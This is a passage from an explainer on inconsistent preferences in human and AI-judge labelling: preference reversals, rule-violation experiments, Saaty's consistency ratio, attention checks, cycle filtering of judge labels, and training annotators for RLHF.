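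| Buying: chose the likely bet, valued the long shot more | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, valued the likely bet more | 10 | 12 |

For selling prices, the imbalance between the two kinds of reversal shrank, but the total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. The market prices themselves had too few reversals for a useful test. Grether and Cox reduced reversals more, but Loomes and colleagues point out that sellers' asking prices in those auctions followed earlier market prices, so shaping may explain part of the reduction.

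These experiments give developers reason to be careful about the feedback they give annotators. If an annotator sees the majority verdict after each label, her labels will probably move towards it. The developer would then see more agreement, but couldn't tell whether the annotator had noticed her mistakes or was copying the others.

### Showing people the rule they broke

A researcher can also ask people whether they regard a contradiction as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this in three stages:

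1. People said which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If someone selected transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the computer could choose A over C for her.
2. They chose between gambles in questions designed to make them break the rules.
3. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed them the conflict. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

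The six rules included transitivity and a version of IIA for single choices, in which someone who picks A from A, B and C must also pick A from A and B. People selected the rules about 85 percent of the time, but those who selected a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When people saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choices in 47 percent of cases and gave up the rule in 13 percent. In just over a third, they still wanted the rule but kept the choices that broke it.

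To check whether people selected rules because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "If A is preferred to B and B to C, then C is preferred to A". People selected these opposites only about 10 percent of the time, so they weren't just agreeing to everything.

Some people may revise their choices to satisfy any rule they have selected, so a revision alone doesn't prove that the original choice was a mistake. Stronger evidence would be people revising more often for the standard rules than for the opposite ones. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data and found a reliable difference only for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and transitivity. It found no good evidence that people saw their violations of the other four rules, including the independence axiom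 of expected utility theory, as mistakes. A new experiment on IIA with 451 people confirmed the original pattern, but with smaller effects.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation when they see one. People might also disagree with those rules. In a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse, people still violated the independence axiom after reading arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both that approach and Nielsen and Rehbeck's as involving some "education" or "preaching", so neither shows what people would think of their choices without guidance.

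The transitivity result is still good evidence that people regard some of their own cycles as mistakes, but it doesn't show that their revised choices reveal a ranking. Someone who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three choices, and each reversal gives a different ranking. If she picks the easiest change, the result will be consistent but arbitrary. A researcher could check for this by asking her about all three pairs again a week later, without mentioning the conflict.

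### Consistency scores

Some decision tools check for contradictions as people answer. In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed a method in which people say how many times more important one criterion is than another, on a scale up to 9. Suppose someone who is judging chatbot answers gives these ratios:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
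| Brevity | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

If accuracy is three times as important as clarity, and clarity three times as important as brevity, accuracy should be nine times as important as brevity. She said five. Saaty measured such discrepancies with the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, which is exactly 3 for a consistent three-by-three matrix and higher otherwise. For three criteria, it is

λ = 1 + k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3)

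where k is the implied ratio divided by the stated one. Here k is 9/5, so λ is about 3.039. The consistency ratio is then

((λ − 3)/2)/0.58

The 0.58 is the average value of (λ − 3)/2 for matrices filled in at random. Her ratio is about 0.03, well below Saaty's usual limit of 0.10.

This ratio doesn't measure cycles. If someone says that accuracy is 1.2 times as important as clarity, clarity 1.2 times as important as brevity, and brevity 1.2 times as important as accuracy, her preferences form a cycle, but she passes with a ratio of 0.03. If she instead says that accuracy is 5 times as important as clarity, clarity 5 times as important as brevity, and accuracy 9 times as important as brevity, her ranking is transitive, but she narrowly fails with 0.101. Her last answer would have to be 25 to be consistent with the first two, but the scale stops at 9.

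People who fail a consistency check are often asked to revise their answers. Revising can catch a typing error, but the easiest way to pass is to calculate the third answer from the first two. The third answer then adds no information about what the person thinks, and a perfect score is not evidence that they had consistent weights.

### Removing people who fail a check

Health researchers often ask people to choose between hypothetical treatments. To check that respondents are paying attention, researchers may repeat a question or include a dominated option, which is worse than the alternative in every respect.

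Repeating a question and offering a dominated option flag different people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents click at random and the other 900 answer carefully. Suppose also that the careful respondents pick against their preference 10 percent of the time on a fairly hard repeated question, but only 2 percent of the time when one option is dominated.

| Check | Random clickers who fail | Careful respondents who fail |
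|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | 50 | 162 |
| Dominated option | 50 | 18 |

If the researcher removes everyone who fails the repeated question, three-quarters of those removed will be careful respondents, and half the people who clicked at random will remain. Careful people fail most often when they find the options nearly equal, so removing them makes the remaining group look more decided than the population.

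The dominated option is a better test of attention, but people who answer sincerely can still fail it. A patient might choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical treatments because she takes a high price as a sign of quality, or prefer more hospital visits because they reassure her. She may disagree with the researcher about which option is worse. The health economists Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere warned in 2006 that deleting "irrational" answers can impose preferences on respondents. Comparing results with and without the people who failed would at least show whether removing them matters.

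### Removing cycles from an AI judge's labels

Developers can remove individual labels instead of removing the people who gave them. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with labels from Qwen2.5-Max, an AI judge that compared each pair of answers from 14 chatbots in both orders. If the verdict changed with the order, they counted the pair as a tie.

For each question, the researchers looked for groups of answers in which one could start at any answer and reach every other by following wins or ties. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and kept only the labels that agreed with this ranking, which removed about 20 percent of the labels. They then trained a smaller model to judge answers, using either the full or the filtered labels.

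| | All labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers caught in a loop (percent) | 64.3 | 50.5 |
| Agreement with people (percent) | 66.5 | 67.1 |

Randomly removing 20 percent of the labels had little effect on the loops, so the improvement in consistency came from choosing which labels to remove. The share of answers caught in loops fell by nearly 14 points, but agreement with people rose by only 0.6 points. Consistent judgments can still be bad, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a loop.

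The loop measure also exaggerates how often verdicts conflict. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the worst beats the best. All seven are in a loop, although only 5 of the 35 possible trios form a cycle. Ties can have the same effect. If a judge can't separate A from B or B from C, but prefers A to C, all three count as inconsistent. The same pattern arises, without any mistake by the drinker, with the cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar.

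Filtering human labels this way would be riskier. If a cycle came from annotators who ranked the answers differently, removing labels would hide their disagreement. In an evenly matched cycle of three answers, the method would treat all three as tied and discard every label, even if each annotator had a clear preference. Filtering out whole annotators can also change what the majority judges harmful.

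### Training annotators to fit the model

A developer can also change how people produce the labels instead of changing the labels themselves. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

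People can compare two clips of a vehicle's behaviour in at least two reasonable ways. Suppose each move loses a point and each coin adds one. In the first clip, a vehicle makes three moves away from its destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In the second, a vehicle makes three moves straight towards its destination, for a total of −3. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first clip, while someone who judges how far each vehicle departed from the best decisions prefers the second. A learning algorithm that assumes one method will misinterpret people who use the other.

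The researchers tried three ways of bringing people closer to a chosen method:

- **Showing the numbers.** When participants could see each clip's score under one method, their choices fitted that method significantly better. There were about 40 people in each group.
- **Training.** With 10 people per group, teaching either method also had a clear effect. When participants moved to a different game, only those trained to add up points still showed it.
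- **Rewording the question.** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people slightly towards adding up points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. There were only nine people per group.

Developers can show the numbers only when they already know the correct scores, so this isn't a practical way to collect chatbot preferences. Rewording the question is easy, but it can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to encourage one method moved people significantly towards another.

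Choices that fit the assumed model more closely also didn't guarantee a better result. In the first game, people trained to add up points made choices that fit the model much better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical problem in recovering rewards from summed points. They could detect the problem because they had set the rewards themselves.

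Chatbot developers don't have that advantage. If they train annotators to put accuracy first, the labels may become more consistent either because the annotators express their views more clearly or because they apply the developer's rule instead of their own views. A developer could leave some annotators untrained, fit a separate reward model to each group's labels, and have users compare the resulting answers blind. If users don't prefer the trained group's version, the extra consistency hasn't helped them.
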